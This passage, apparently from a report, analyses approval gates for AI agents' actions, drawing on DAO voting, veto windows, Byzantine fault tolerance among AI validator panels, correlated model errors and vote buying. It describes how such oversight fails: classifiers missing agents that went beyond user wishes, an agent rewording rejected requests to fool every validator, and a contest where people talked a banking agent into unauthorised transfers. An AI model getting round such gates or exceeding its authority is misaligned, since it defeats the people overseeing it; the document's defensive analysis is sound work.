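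A lower quorum lets fewer people decide for everyone, and it reduces the number of votes an attacker has to buy. If every vote counted towards the quorum, a vote against a proposal could help it pass by bringing turnout up to the required level. Arbitrum avoids this by counting only votes in favour and abstentions.

The better default depends on what is at stake. Let q be the share of requests that are harmful, H the loss from executing a harmful one, and D the cost of holding up a harmless one. When the quorum is missed, staying shut is better if

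q × H > (1 − q) × D

For large payments, suppose as before that 1% are fraudulent, that a fraud costs $250,000 and that a delay costs $1,000. The expected loss from fraud is $2,500 per payment and the expected cost of delaying legitimate payments is $990, so the gate should stay shut. For a $500 order of printer paper, with the same 1% risk and a delay that costs $20, the expected loss is $5 and the expected cost of delay is $19.80, so the gate should open.

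The calculation assumes that harmful requests are no more common when people are away, which is risky if somebody can choose when to make them. *Updating the Code of Conduct & DAO Procedures to Become Living Documents* (2026) proposes a holiday break for Arbitrum from 18 December 2026 to 4 January 2027. A purchasing agent would keep running during that break. If the veto window were two days and nobody was watching, a bad payment it submitted on 20 December would go through by the 22nd. The veto window should therefore pause whenever nobody is available to review payments.

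Blocking an action until it is approved can be riskier than allowing it. If an attacker is copying the organisation's customer records, the copying can continue while the agent waits for permission to disconnect the server. An organisation could let the agent take such protective actions immediately and require a vote to reverse them.

### Ways of asking less often

All the practical remedies reduce what the voters have to look at, and in doing so they give somebody else power over the outcome.

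Sorting actions by risk is the most common remedy. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe an "Approval Gate" that first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows actions on a low-risk list, and sends everything else to a person. The lists depend on whether an action can be undone and how much damage it could do. For example, reading a file would be allowed automatically, while deleting a backup might need a vote.

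The person who writes the lists then makes most of the decisions. In the running example, that person decides 1,960 calls a day, and the validators decide 40. Huang and Zhou warn that the scheme depends on accurate classification. Lists that are too coarse block safe actions, while very detailed ones take a lot of work to maintain.

Claude Code's "auto mode" uses such a classifier. The agent can read files and edit them within the project without approval. The classifier checks riskier actions against more than twenty default rules, which Anthropic writes and users can change. In Anthropic's early tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

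If the purchasing agent's classifier had the same error rates, about 7 of the 40 consequential calls would skip the vote each day, and about 8 harmless ones would go to a vote unnecessarily. Changing the voting rule could not help with those 7, because the validators would never see them. Sending the validators a random sample of the calls the classifier let through would be sensible. The agent should also have no influence over how its own requests are classified. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from what the classifier reads, so that they cannot lead it to a bad decision.

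Voters can also approve a limit in advance. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes state-dependent permission rules for agents on ledgers, including spending limits, keys that expire and authority that lasts for a set time. The five validators might vote once to let the agent spend up to $50,000 a month with existing suppliers, instead of holding hundreds of votes. If the rule covers every route to the money, the agent can't waste more than that each month without another vote.

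Rules written in advance work less well for harms that can't be measured in dollars, and people are not very good at writing them, probably because they have to foresee what the agent might try. In the study of permission policies, participants who wrote their rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those the system asked each time. That figure comes from the first 94 participants, only 16 of whom wrote policies, so the true gap could be between 10 and 40 points.

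With batching, the voters still decide, but they vote on a list of requests instead of each request separately. Suppose the agent groups its 40 requests into four lists of ten similar purchases, and each validator spends ten minutes on a list. The work falls from 10 person-hours to about 3.3. A list can also reveal a pattern, such as four payments to one supplier that are each just below the limit. But a bad item is easier to overlook among nine good ones, and rejecting the list delays all ten. Whoever groups the requests has some control over what the voters notice, which is a good reason not to let the agent do the grouping.

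Approving a plan is a similar idea. People reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that they engage with plans more than with single commands. But they may reject plans because they dislike the approach rather than because they spotted a danger. The enforcement point would also have to check that each later action belongs to the approved plan.

A veto window requires no action from voters who have no objection. Suppose any one of the five validators can block the payment within two days, and each recognises a fraud 80% of the time when they look. If all five look, the fraud passes only 0.03% of the time, the same as under a rule requiring unanimous approval. If each looks at only one notice in five, each has a 16% chance of stopping the fraud, and it passes 0.84⁵ = 42% of the time. Under the 3-of-5 vote described earlier, it passes 5.8% of the time. A veto window's protection therefore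 depends on people checking the notices, and the organisation should pay somebody to do so.

Security councils can also handle emergencies. Arbitrum's has 12 elected members, and any nine can make a change with no delay. They may use this power only in a true security emergency and must publish an explanation afterwards. Balietti and colleagues observe that quick, top-down decisions often outperform fragmented efforts in a crisis, which supports having such a council.

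The council itself judges whether an emergency exists. The DAO can vote to remove the council's powers, but this takes at least 42 days, while the council can act in minutes. For AI agents, letting a small committee stop an action quickly seems safer than letting it approve one quickly. A wrongful stop still does damage, but the organisation can usually restart the agent.

### Competing with operators who have no gate

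An operator who accepts these delays may lose business to one who doesn't. If a supplier offers a discount for 24 hours, an agent that needs two days for approval will miss it. Reviewing 40 requests a day would cost the purchasing organisation $250,000 in labour alone over a year of 250 working days.

There is little direct evidence on how much approval gates slow work. Anthropic reports that its business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes than those who don't. Some of that difference may be because busier or more skilled teams choose auto mode. The comparison is also between two kinds of gate, so it doesn't show what an operator would gain by having none.

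A selfish operator would still want a gate if it prevented enough of the operator's own losses, but would ignore harm to other people. If half the damage from a bad action falls on outsiders, the $250,000 gate has to prevent $500,000 of damage a year before the operator breaks even. Every operator might prefer that all of them had gates, yet each could do better by being the only one without a gate. Voluntary gates will therefore tend to disappear where competition is strongest, or survive only in a form that approves nearly everything.

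Making the gate less of a burden can keep operators from abandoning it, so a lighter gate may prevent more harm than a strict one that they turn off. Anthropic says that Gusto, a software company, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to switch off permission checks entirely. About 10% of its sessions since then have included at least one blocked action.

Other incentives have to come from outside. A law that applies to every competitor removes the advantage of skipping the gate, at least within one country. An insurer could charge less for gated agents, although the discount would have to cover most of the $250,000. Making operators pay for harm to outsiders would also help if courts could trace the harm and the operator had the money.

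Banks and cloud providers are especially well placed to require a gate, because agents depend on them to act. If a bank refused large transfers by agents unless each transfer had independent approval, all its customers would face the same delay. Some would move to a bank without the rule, so the large banks would probably have to adopt it together.

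## Automatic validators: smart contracts, AI panels and simulated voters

An organisation can avoid most of the delay and labour of a gate by automating the approval. A smart contract can check each action against fixed rules, a panel of AI models can vote on it, or a model can predict how human voters would have decided. But all three methods make different mistakes from people.

### Fixed rules in a smart contract

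In the prototype by Jan and colleagues, an AI planner chooses an action, and software sends the smart contract a request containing the agent's identity, the type of action, its parameters (such as the quantity to order) and a hash of the observations behind it. The contract first checks that the agent is on its approved list, then that the parameters are within the safety limits in the policy for that type of action. It rejects a request that fails either check. Otherwise, it saves the request and broadcasts an approval, which triggers the action.

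The algorithm stores the hash of the observations but doesn't use it to decide anything. If a faulty sensor reported that a full warehouse was empty, an order within the limits would still pass.

In the test, three computers kept copies of a permissioned ledger. Over 50 trials, the contract added 0.4 seconds to an average decision time of 1.42 seconds. The planner's reasoning took about a second, longer than the 0.35–0.45 seconds for the ledger check. Throughput fell by 18%, from about 55 to 45 transactions a second, and requests began to queue when more than 50 agents ran at once.

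Neither the delay nor the throughput would be a problem for the purchasing agent. An extra 0.4 seconds on each of its 2,000 daily calls adds up to about 13 minutes a day, and 45 transactions a second is almost four million a day.

The contract blocked 14 unsafe actions, but the baseline had no rule check, so the comparison can't show how much the ledger itself added. To measure that, the researchers would have needed a third version with the same rules on an ordinary server. They would also have needed to test attacks, since a ledger's main advantage is that one intruder can't quietly change the rules. The reported tests don't include an attempt to alter a limit or take over one of the three computers.

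A rule check without a ledger can be much faster. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a system in which a signed "passport" lists what an agent may do and how much it may spend. The agent's software checks every tool call against the passport before running it. Over 1,000 requests, the median check took 53 milliseconds, including about 10 to sign a record of the decision but excluding the request's journey to the server and back. That is roughly an eighth of the ledger check's time, although the two systems ran different rules on different machines. A version that ran locally took 174 milliseconds because it had to start a separate program. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the system.

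The company also ran a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorised transfers. They succeeded in 74.6% of 788 attempts under a permissive policy and in none of 879 attempts under the strictest one, where a $5,000 prize went unclaimed. But the strictest policy gave the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of $0, so it would have blocked honest transfers too. The contest is good evidence that persuading the model doesn't by itself get a transfer past the rule check, but it doesn't show how well a policy that allows real payments would distinguish fraudulent ones from honest ones.

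The obvious rule for the purchasing agent is to allow payments only to approved suppliers. That would stop the $250,000 payment, but also the first payment to every honest new supplier. Uchibeke's specification includes a third outcome for such cases, escalation, but a person or another system would still have to judge the supplier, and the published software did not yet implement escalation.

### Agreement among AI modules

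A panel of AI models could read the invoice, search the company register and vote within a minute or so, but one of the models might be faulty, or an attacker might have tampered with it. deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose handling this with the methods that keep ledgers consistent. In computer science, a "Byzantine" component is one that may fail in any way, including by sending different false information to different partners. They would have several AI "modules" decide together, preferably with different designs and training data, instead of trying to perfect one model.

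The limit is the same as for a ledger's computers (N ≥ 3f + 1, with a quorum of 2f + 1), so tolerating one faulty module takes four modules and a quorum of three. Suppose modules A, B, C and D are judging the payment, and A is the current leader. The protocol that deVadoss and Artzt favour, Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, has three phases:

1. Pre-prepare: A sends its proposed verdict, say "approve", to B, C and D.
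2. Prepare: the modules tell each other which verdict they received and are ready to accept. A module moves on when it knows that three of the four, counting itself, have the same one.
3. Commit: each module that has got this far announces it. The verdict becomes final for a module once three have made the announcement.

Suppose A is faulty and sends "approve" to B and C but "reject" to D. "Approve" can get support from A, B and C, but "reject" can get it only from A and D, so D will never finalise it. If A sends a different message to each module, or sends nothing, no verdict gets three supporters, and the modules time out and move to a new leader. The bank can act once two modules (f + 1) report the same final verdict, because at least one of them must be sound.

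This guarantees that the sound modules finish with the same verdict, but no step checks the verdict against the facts. On an ordinary ledger that hardly matters, because the computers all run the same program on the same input, and any working copy gets the right result. An AI model can follow the protocol and still be wrong about the supplier. If B, C and D all accept a forged invoice, the protocol will finalise "approve" just as it would for a real one. deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that modules with a shared bias could consistently agree on a bad decision, and that the guarantee no longer holds if a single flaw affects more than f of them.

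AI modules can also disagree without any of them being faulty in the protocol's sense. If two classify the supplier as genuine and two don't, both verdicts may fall short of the three votes required, and the panel has to pass the case to a person or try again. Retries take time, and *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) points out that when there are several bad leaders in a row, each adds another round. Its design has evaluators score every module's answer at once and combines the scores with a type of median, which resists manipulation as long as most evaluators are honest.

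Some researchers have let language models handle the whole process of reaching agreement, with mixed results. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on a number between 0 and 50. The agents had no reason to prefer one number to another. Even with no saboteur in the group, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement, and most of the rest timed out. Groups of 16 did worse than groups of 4. With the better of the two models tested, a warning that saboteurs might be present cut the success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

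Both models were small and from the same family, and the larger succeeded four times as often as the smaller, so the best current models would probably do much better. But an organisation has little reason to rely on models to count votes, since a few lines of ordinary code can do it without error. Models are only needed for the judgement behind each vote.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) is more encouraging. On school mathematics problems, groups of language-model agents maintained a consensus with up to six malicious members, or 85.7% of the group, whereas the classical limit is below a third. That limit assumes that parties can't tell from a message whether it is true. A model can check a sum by redoing it, even if six other agents give the wrong answer, but it can't check a supplier's registration that way, so the higher tolerance probably wouldn't carry over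 to the payment.

### One vote to brake

deVadoss and Artzt give the example of a self-driving car with five decision modules. There is an object on the road. Four modules take it for a plastic bag and vote to continue, while one takes it for a person and votes to brake. The majority prevails and the car drives on. In the example the object really is a bag, so the vote has spared the passengers a pointless stop.

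The same rule is alarming if the object is a person. Suppose each module independently fails to recognise a person 10% of the time and mistakes a bag for a person 1% of the time. If the car needs three votes to brake, it fails to brake for 0.9% of people and brakes for about one bag in 100,000. If any single module can make the car brake, it fails to brake for one person in 100,000 and brakes for 4.9% of bags.

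The single veto looks better, at least on a quiet street, because hitting a person is so much worse than stopping for a bag. On a motorway, braking suddenly for one bag in twenty could cause crashes. deVadoss and Artzt discuss this trade-off and suggest requiring unanimity for extremely sensitive actions and a majority for routine ones. They also note that a majority rule can miss a hazard that only one specialised module detects. In thick fog, for example, the radar module may be the only one with useful evidence.

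A veto lets one broken module stop everything, which Byzantine fault tolerance is designed to prevent. This is a minor problem for a payment, because the $250,000 can wait an hour while the finance director finds out why one model rejected the payment. A car at speed can't be paused for that kind of check. A payment panel could reasonably let any one module refer a case to a person.

The system should also be slow to remove modules that disagree with the rest. deVadoss and Artzt suggest that a supervisor could flag, restart or replace a module that disagrees with the consensus too often. That makes sense for a broken sensor, but it could also remove the one module that repeatedly detects something the others miss.

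### How often models make the same mistakes

The Space Shuttle, which deVadoss and Artzt cite as a precedent, had four main flight computers that could outvote a faulty one. All four ran the same software, so NASA added a fifth computer with independently written software in case the four shared a bug. An AI panel needs similar independence, and measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that using models from different companies provides only some of it.

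*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A second accurate model may therefore be less useful as a check on the first than its accuracy suggests.

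Two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong can choose different answers, but an approval vote has only one wrong answer, so any two models that are wrong about a payment vote the same way.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how many independent voters a panel is really worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and used a standard formula from survey statistics:

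effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel was worth 2.2 votes. Adding more models of this kind could never raise that above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would be expected. When the nine were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The test may exaggerate the problem, because it included many sentences that people disagree about, and some answers counted as errors could be defensible readings. But Kohli found a similar number of effective votes (2.0) on a different task, choosing the better of two AI-written answers.

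With so little independence among its members, a panel's majority vote may do no better than the best member alone. The table gives results for Kohli's three sets of language questions and for *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models.

| Test | Models in panel | Majority vote correct | Best single model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs, first set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
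| Kohli, sentence pairs, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

For 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote often rejected the correct answer. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The comparison is a little unfair to panels, because the researchers identified the best model after marking the answers. The best model was one of Alibaba's Qwen models in Kohli's first set and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the second. An organisation that had to choose in advance might easily pick a worse one. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping products, a panel of 21 judges was worth only about 2.6 independent votes but still outperformed every individual judge. A panel can therefore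 be useful, as long as the organisation doesn't count each approval as an independent opinion.

Averages over pairs of models can also understate how often the entire panel fails at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of them (5.2%), so no voting rule that selects one of the models' answers could have got those right. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3%. With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%, but Chen found the same pattern in tests of computer code.

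Mixing model families is the usual remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows why it helps less than one might expect. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

P(both accept a false claim) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

In one study of 15 open models, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 on one measure. Two validators that each miss 20% of frauds would both miss 4% if their errors were independent, 9.8% with a correlation of 0.36, and 8.2% with a correlation of 0.26. Using better models that each miss 15%, with the correlation still at 0.36, would lower the figure to 6.8%. Mixing families helped less in the study itself than in this example. The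 rate of shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% on one measure and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% on another.

The same researchers found a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They put a claim and its opposite to each model separately, for example that 61 is below 72 and that it is above 72. If two models accept both claims, they must share at least one error. An organisation could do this with "this account belongs to the supplier" and "this account belongs to someone else". After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the method caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the data. It missed the rest because both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, as they would tend to do with a good forgery.

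All these studies used ordinary questions, not ones chosen to defeat a particular panel. A fraudster, or an agent that keeps rewording a rejected request, would search for cases that fool every model, so the real rate of shared error could be well above the 10% assumed in the earlier calculation for five voters. The purchasing panel would probably benefit more from giving one model access to the bank's records and another access to the company register than from having five models from five companies read the same invoice.

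### Voting once, in advance

Another approach is to ask people for their views beforehand and use a model to answer for them when a decision comes up. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018) built an early version for cases where a self-driving car's brakes have failed and somebody will die whatever it does.

People first compare pairs of outcomes, such as a self-driving car hitting a wall and killing its three passengers, or swerving and killing a pedestrian. The system uses these answers to fit a model of each person's preferences, based on features such as the number of victims and their ages. It then merges the individual models into one for the whole group. When the car faces a new dilemma, the system applies a voting rule to the preferences that the merged model predicts. The data came from the Moral Machine website, where 1.3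 million people had made 18.3 million comparisons, or about 14 each.

The researchers also proved a result that makes the final step very fast. They assumed that a voter's score for an option is a typical value plus random noise, with the same amount of noise for every option. The option with the highest typical value then wins, or at least ties, under any voting rule that treats all options alike and never penalises one for gaining support. The car can therefore calculate one number per option instead of simulating an election.

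A simulated vote has a clear advantage here, because no real vote could be held in the time it takes a car to crash. But visitors to a website are not a representative sample of the public. Noothigattu and colleagues meant the system to choose among bad outcomes, and only after every technical and legal way out had failed, whereas an approval gate usually has the option of doing nothing. The hardest questions for a gate also tend to be factual, such as whether a supplier exists, and a survey of preferences cannot answer them.

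Language models make simulated voting far more flexible because they can read a proposal in plain English. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) describes a typical method. Researchers give the model a survey respondent's profile, including age, education and ideology, and have it predict whether that person voted Democrat or Republican. They can repeat the question several times and take the most common answer as the person's vote. They then check both the individual predictions and the group's total, which can give very different results. If the model mislabels ten Democrats as Republicans and ten Republicans as Democrats, the total is correct even though the model misrepresented 20 people.

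Simulated people also tend to be too alike. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people with "digital twins", AI imitations of particular individuals. In judgements about fairness, the twins came close to the average human answer, but their answers varied less. They also exaggerated the link between being conservative and opposing regulation. If simulated validators behave the same way, a panel of them will agree more often than the real panel would, and the vote most likely to be missing is a lone objection that might have stopped a bad payment.

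More data about each person should help. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) contrasts twins based on a few demographic facts and stated preferences with one of Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, whose developers could train it on many of his books. Few voters have written any books, so twins built from more data would represent some people much better than others. Even an excellent twin of the finance director couldn't take into account that the warehouse filled up this morning unless somebody had entered that information.

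### DAO-AI

In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of an AI voter in this field, trying the AI voter of the same name on 3,383 past proposals from eight large DAOs, including Uniswap, Lido and Arbitrum. One tool collects the proposal and voting records, another analyses the forum discussion, a third tracks how the votes came in over time, and a fourth looks at market prices around the vote. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, receives the results and is instructed to choose the option that will maximise the organisation's long-term growth, and to explain why.

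DAO-AI chose the winning option 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter among those who had voted at least five times. The agent could see the running tally, but its accuracy depended little on it. When the researchers gave it only what was available before voting began, it still matched 91.7% of outcomes. Xia and colleagues call their study the most systematic evaluation to date, and take the results as a sign that current models can already approximate a typical voter.

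The result is less impressive than it looks, because most DAO votes are easy to predict. Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier (2026), in *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance*, studied 127,281 proposals and found that options expressing approval received about 80% of the voting power. The option that the proposal's author voted for received a share 58.8 percentage points higher than an otherwise similar option. In proposals where the author voted, about a third of this advantage came from the author's own tokens. A program that always chose the same option as the author would presumably match most outcomes without reading the proposals.

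DAO-AI's own results fit this explanation. It matched the outcome of 99.1% of 2,553 two-way votes on proposals to change something. It matched 63.7% of 398 two-way votes on proposals that did not call for a change, only slightly above the human voters' 61.2%. It matched 54.2% of the 156 contested votes, where the winning option had no more than 60% of the voting power. Among contested votes between two options, it matched 58.1%, not much better than chance.

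The comparison with human voters has another weakness, because someone who votes against a proposal that passes may have been right. Capponi and colleagues looked at token prices after the votes for signs of good judgement. Depending on the type of proposal, prices rose after 32% to 52% of the options DAO-AI endorsed and 46% to 48% of those the members chose. This is little evidence that either was good at picking proposals that raise the price.

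A simulated voter used as an approval gate should be judged by the share of harmful actions it rejects and the share of harmless ones it lets through. DAO-AI's score gives neither. Agreement with past votes is the wrong measure because, if 1% of large payments are fraudulent, a program that approves everything will agree with a perfect panel 99% of the time and stop no fraud. A tendency to side with a proposal's author would also be particularly dangerous here, since the agent being checked writes every request.

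A newer model might well do better on the contested votes, because GPT-4o mini was a small and cheap model even in 2025. Some projects already use AI voters without that evidence. Ballandies and colleagues mention the UOMI Network, where AI agents vote for token holders under rules set in advance on the ledger. If many holders rely on the same agent, its operator could gain a great deal of power.

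In *QOC DAO*, Jansen and Verdot (2025) propose a more gradual shift from human to AI evaluators. Voters would first score each option against weighted criteria, such as cost and security risk, instead of just voting yes or no. Later, AI agents that imitate different groups of stakeholders would do the scoring while people kept the final decision. Eventually the agents would decide too. People could at least see from the scores why a proposal failed. The paper also recommends statistical checks for outlying scores to catch manipulation, but these could flag an evaluator who was the only one to notice a forged invoice. The paper is a proposal and doesn't test when the agents would be good enough to take over.

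The purchasing organisation could test this by running a simulated panel alongside the five real validators for a year, without giving it any power, and adding some invented fraudulent payments to the queue. If the simulated panel caught as many of the frauds as the people did, it could start approving smaller payments alone.

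## Capture of the vote

The voters described so far were honest, even when they were wrong. But anyone who would gain from a bad payment has a reason to control the votes on it, and in many DAOs votes can be bought.

### The price of a majority

Capture is worthwhile when enough votes cost less than the decision is worth. Suppose a DAO has issued one million tokens, each with one vote, and its members cast 80,000 votes against paying $250,000 to the new supplier. If nobody else votes in favour, the supplier's owner needs 80,001 votes to get the payment approved, which is only 8% of the votes in existence. A quorum makes this harder only if it is higher:

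votes needed = max(A + 1, Q)

Here A is the number of votes against and Q is the quorum of votes in favour. With a quorum of 100,000, the owner would need 10% of all votes.

At $5 a token, 80,001 tokens cost about $400,000, which is more than the payment. But the owner can sell them again after the vote. Capture is profitable if

G > N × (P − R) + F

where G is the gain from the decision, N is the number of tokens needed, P and R are the purchase and resale prices, and F is the cost of fees and interest. If the tokens resell for $4.50, the votes cost only about $40,000 plus fees. The owner could also use them to approve a second payment before selling.

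In practice, a large token purchase pushes up the price, and other members may notice and turn out to vote. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, estimated the cost for five large DAOs. For the ten most recently completed proposals at each, as of April 2026, they calculated the market value of enough tokens to match all the votes cast. The average ranged from $9.7 million at ENS, which manages names for Ethereum addresses, to $302.6 million at Uniswap. These are purchase prices, so the net cost may be much lower for a buyer who can resell the tokens.

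Capturing a DAO that approves AI actions could cost far less than the decisions it controls are worth. The price of a token depends on what its owners expect to earn from it, such as a share of the treasury. If the DAO also decided whether a company could release an AI model worth $1 billion, its tokens might still trade at $5, and $400,000 might be enough to buy the decision.

### Who already holds the votes

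Some parties can capture a vote without buying anything. In *Systematizing DAO Governance*, Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026) started with all 7,864 organisations listed on the voting site Tally and removed tests, duplicates and projects they could not match to price data. This left 54 DAOs, 52 of which had usable data on delegates. In the median DAO on 5 October 2026, the largest delegate controlled 41.6% of the delegated voting power and the ten largest controlled 97.8%.

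In 24 of the 38 DAOs where the largest delegate's votes could be compared with the quorum, that delegate had enough votes to meet it alone. Others could still vote against a proposal, so meeting the quorum does not guarantee that it passes. The figures also count addresses instead of people, and one person may control several addresses, which would make power more concentrated than the figures show. But a large delegate may represent thousands of token holders who are happy with how it votes.

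Fewer than half of the 54 DAOs had completed a vote in the previous year, so many in the sample were nearly dormant. But the pattern was almost the same among active DAOs, where one delegate could meet the quorum in 14 of 23. Large, well-known DAOs vary widely in how concentrated their voting power is. According to *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025), it took 16 delegates to together hold more than half of the voting power at Uniswap and 13 at Compound, a cryptocurrency lending service, but a single delegate controlled half at ENS.

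Older studies found similar concentration. Halaburda (2025), in *The hidden danger of re-centralization in blockchain platforms*, cites research in which eight addresses held about half the votes at Compound. Balietti and colleagues cite an analysis of 342 DAOs in which voters who each had more than 5% of the votes on a proposal together controlled 76.2% of them. They also report that in 7.5% of 872 DAOs, the project's developers, administrators and other insiders had enough votes on average to decide the outcome alone.

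Rules that DAOs adopted for security or convenience add to the problem. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined 48 DAOs with large treasuries, using ledger data from September 2025. In 32 of the 36 that require owners to register their tokens before voting, owners had registered fewer than half of the eligible tokens. At ENS, registered tokens made up 4.1% of all tokens issued. An attacker who registered slightly more than that could outvote everyone else combined.

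### Bought and borrowed votes

In July 2024, a group led by a large token holder known as Humpy won a vote to assign 499,000 tokens from Compound's treasury, worth about $24 million, to an investment product the group controlled, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024). Many members called it an attack, although the votes were valid under Compound's rules.

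*On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Over four months, 29 addresses received 563,790 tokens from exchanges, and the group borrowed another 118,089 through Compound's own lending service. DAO members on the forum suspected that the group had about 325,000, less than half the true number. Two earlier proposals had failed, which probably made opponents complacent about the third. More than 80% of the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes, and the proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes.

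The group had about 6.8% of Compound's ten million tokens, close to the 8% in the example above. At the price implied by The Block's figures, the tokens from exchanges were worth about $27 million, more than the $24 million at stake. The plan could still make financial sense because the group kept those tokens after the vote.

The group later agreed to cancel the proposal in exchange for a Compound product that would pay a return to people who locked up Compound's tokens, as Unchained's *Compound governance attackers agree to cancel proposal in exchange for staking product* reports. DL News notes that the returns would go to large holders like Humpy, so the group still gained from the deal. By some estimates, the 499,000 tokens would also have given Humpy enough votes to influence later decisions, so capturing a treasury can help an attacker win further votes.

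Borrowing can make votes much cheaper. A "flash loan" is taken out and repaid within a single transaction on the ledger, so the borrower needs almost no money. In April 2022, an attacker used flash loans to win a vote at Beanstalk, another cryptocurrency project, and emptied its funds, a loss that Balietti and colleagues put at $182 million. A DAO can prevent this by counting only tokens that voters held before the proposal appeared, but that does not stop somebody who borrows tokens a week before the proposal.

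Temporary owners also lack the long-term financial stake that is supposed to make token holders careful. Balietti and colleagues describe how a trader could bet on a fall in the token's price and then vote for a decision that causes one.

A buyer can even rent votes while the owner keeps the tokens. *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* describes several markets for this, including private deals, auctions and open vote-selling platforms. LobbyFi, one such platform, sells the use of votes that token owners delegate to it. According to Arbitrum's *DAO Discussion*, a buyer paid 5 ether (about $10,000) in April 2025 for 19.3 million votes in an election to an Arbitrum oversight committee. The tokens behind those votes were worth about $6.5 million, so the buyer paid roughly 0.15% of their value. At that rate, the 80,001 votes in the example would cost about $600 instead of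 $400,000.

The candidate, who had not asked for the votes, did not win. Participants in the discussion attributed this to LobbyFi's openness, because delegates who saw the purchase moved their own votes to other candidates. Many participants opposed a ban, arguing that it would only drive the trade into private deals. The Arbitrum Foundation preferred to discourage the practice and penalise it where there was clear evidence. Ordinary members were also at an unfair disadvantage, since they could add to their votes after the election began only by renting more.

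In late 2025, a governance security company bought votes through LobbyFi in the election for Arbitrum's Security Council, which handles emergencies. In blockful's *[DAO Discussion] Governance Security*, the company says it wanted to test the DAO's defences and would resign if it won. Delegates who still had votes to cast pushed it out of the top six, and it did not win a seat. Another participant complained that the company had endangered Arbitrum's credibility for a spectacle.

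The purchase reportedly cost 1.4 ether, but blockful estimated that guaranteeing a seat would take 30 million tokens, worth about $8.5 million. Both elections are evidence that an alert community can resist a buyer who acts in public, though Compound's members had much less warning.

### False identities

Square-root voting fails if voters can split their tokens between many wallets, but some designers have hoped that transaction fees would make splitting too expensive. Bennett and colleagues proved that they do not. If a voter has a large number of tokens, a, and each wallet costs c tokens in fees to set up and use, the most votes the voter can get is approximately

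votes = a ÷ (2 × √c)

Under square-root voting, an honest voter with 10,000 tokens in one wallet has about 100 votes. If each wallet carries a fee of one token, an attacker with the same 10,000 tokens can get 5,000 votes by splitting them across many wallets. Raising the fee to 100 tokens cuts that to 500 votes, but at $5 a token, every small voter would also have to pay $500. The attacker's votes still grow in proportion to their tokens, which square-root voting was meant to prevent.

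The table shows how much this could matter. The first cost column assumes one token, one vote. The second shows what an attacker would have paid to match the same voters if the DAOs had used square-root voting without identity checks.

| DAO | One token, one vote | Square-root voting, false identities |
|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 |
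| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 |

The second column assumes that the honest voters keep their tokens in the same wallets and do not react. If they noticed thousands of new wallets and voted in greater numbers, the cost would rise, but it would have to rise more than a thousandfold to match the cost in the first column.

### Signers, agendas and upgrade keys

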